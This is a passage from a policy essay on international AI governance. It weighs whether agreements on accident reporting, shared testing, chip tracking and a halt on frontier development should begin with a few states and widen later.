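Inspection tools need more trust than vaccines do, however. China would have good reason to suspect that a monitoring device designed in the United States might also spy on it, and the American government would have the same suspicion of a Chinese device. 青原 already objects to a few countries exporting a single set of standards. The founding members could reduce the suspicion by publishing their designs and letting engineers from other countries test them before asking those countries to join. They would give up little, because verification methods are more useful when rivals use them too.

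### Accident reports, testing and a halt

The conditions for starting small look quite different for different kinds of AI agreement. The 1998 paper similarly treated security as the field least suited to starting small, but some AI agreements concern security and others do not.

| Type of agreement | What a few members gain before others join | What an outsider can do to them | Does starting small suit it? |
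|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents and flaws | Early warning about each other's systems | Withhold its own reports | Yes |
| Shared testing methods | Cheaper tests and comparable results | Release systems it has not tested | Yes |
| Tracking of chips | Knowledge of where members' chips are | Build up a stock that nobody monitors | Partly |
| A limit on training, or a halt | Time, until the nearest outsider catches up | Cause the disaster itself | Only if the founders include every leading developer's country |

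Accident reporting is well suited to sequential construction. According to 青原, flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Differences in governments' reporting thresholds and disclosure rules delayed the response. Two countries that agreed on a common form would benefit from the first report, and each new member would add information without weakening anyone's duties. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September could begin this way. Thorbecke also proposes direct channels between companies and researchers in the two countries.

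Governments in such an agreement will be tempted to leave the worst cases out of their reports, because a report may reveal what a secret system can do. This weakness would remain however many members the agreement had, but with only two, each government can at least learn from experience how much the other is willing to share.

Shared testing also works with few members. Governments that use the same tests for dangerous capabilities can rely on one another's results instead of repeating the work. They can also test open-weight models from non-member countries without permission, because anyone can download them. The founders have no strong reason to exclude anyone, and they would lose little by letting other countries adopt the methods before joining.

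青原 recommends a different easy start, in which states first work together on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and move to harder ones as trust grows. China would pursue this through the United Nations and its own new cooperation organisation, with developing countries fully involved. This is inclusive formation in the terms of the 1998 argument, and it would probably be easy to agree. But a joint weather-warning system does not restrain anyone's frontier AI. Once the easy subjects ran out, the members would face the usual difficulty of tightening a large agreement, especially if they decided by consensus.

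An agreement to halt frontier AI development needs the states with the most dangerous developers first, however reluctant their governments are. At present these are the United States and China. Admitting the most committed states first would be the wrong order. New Zealand, for example, may be more committed than either superpower, but its early signature would hardly reduce the risk. Other states could join later in stages, with priority for those closest to building their own frontier systems.
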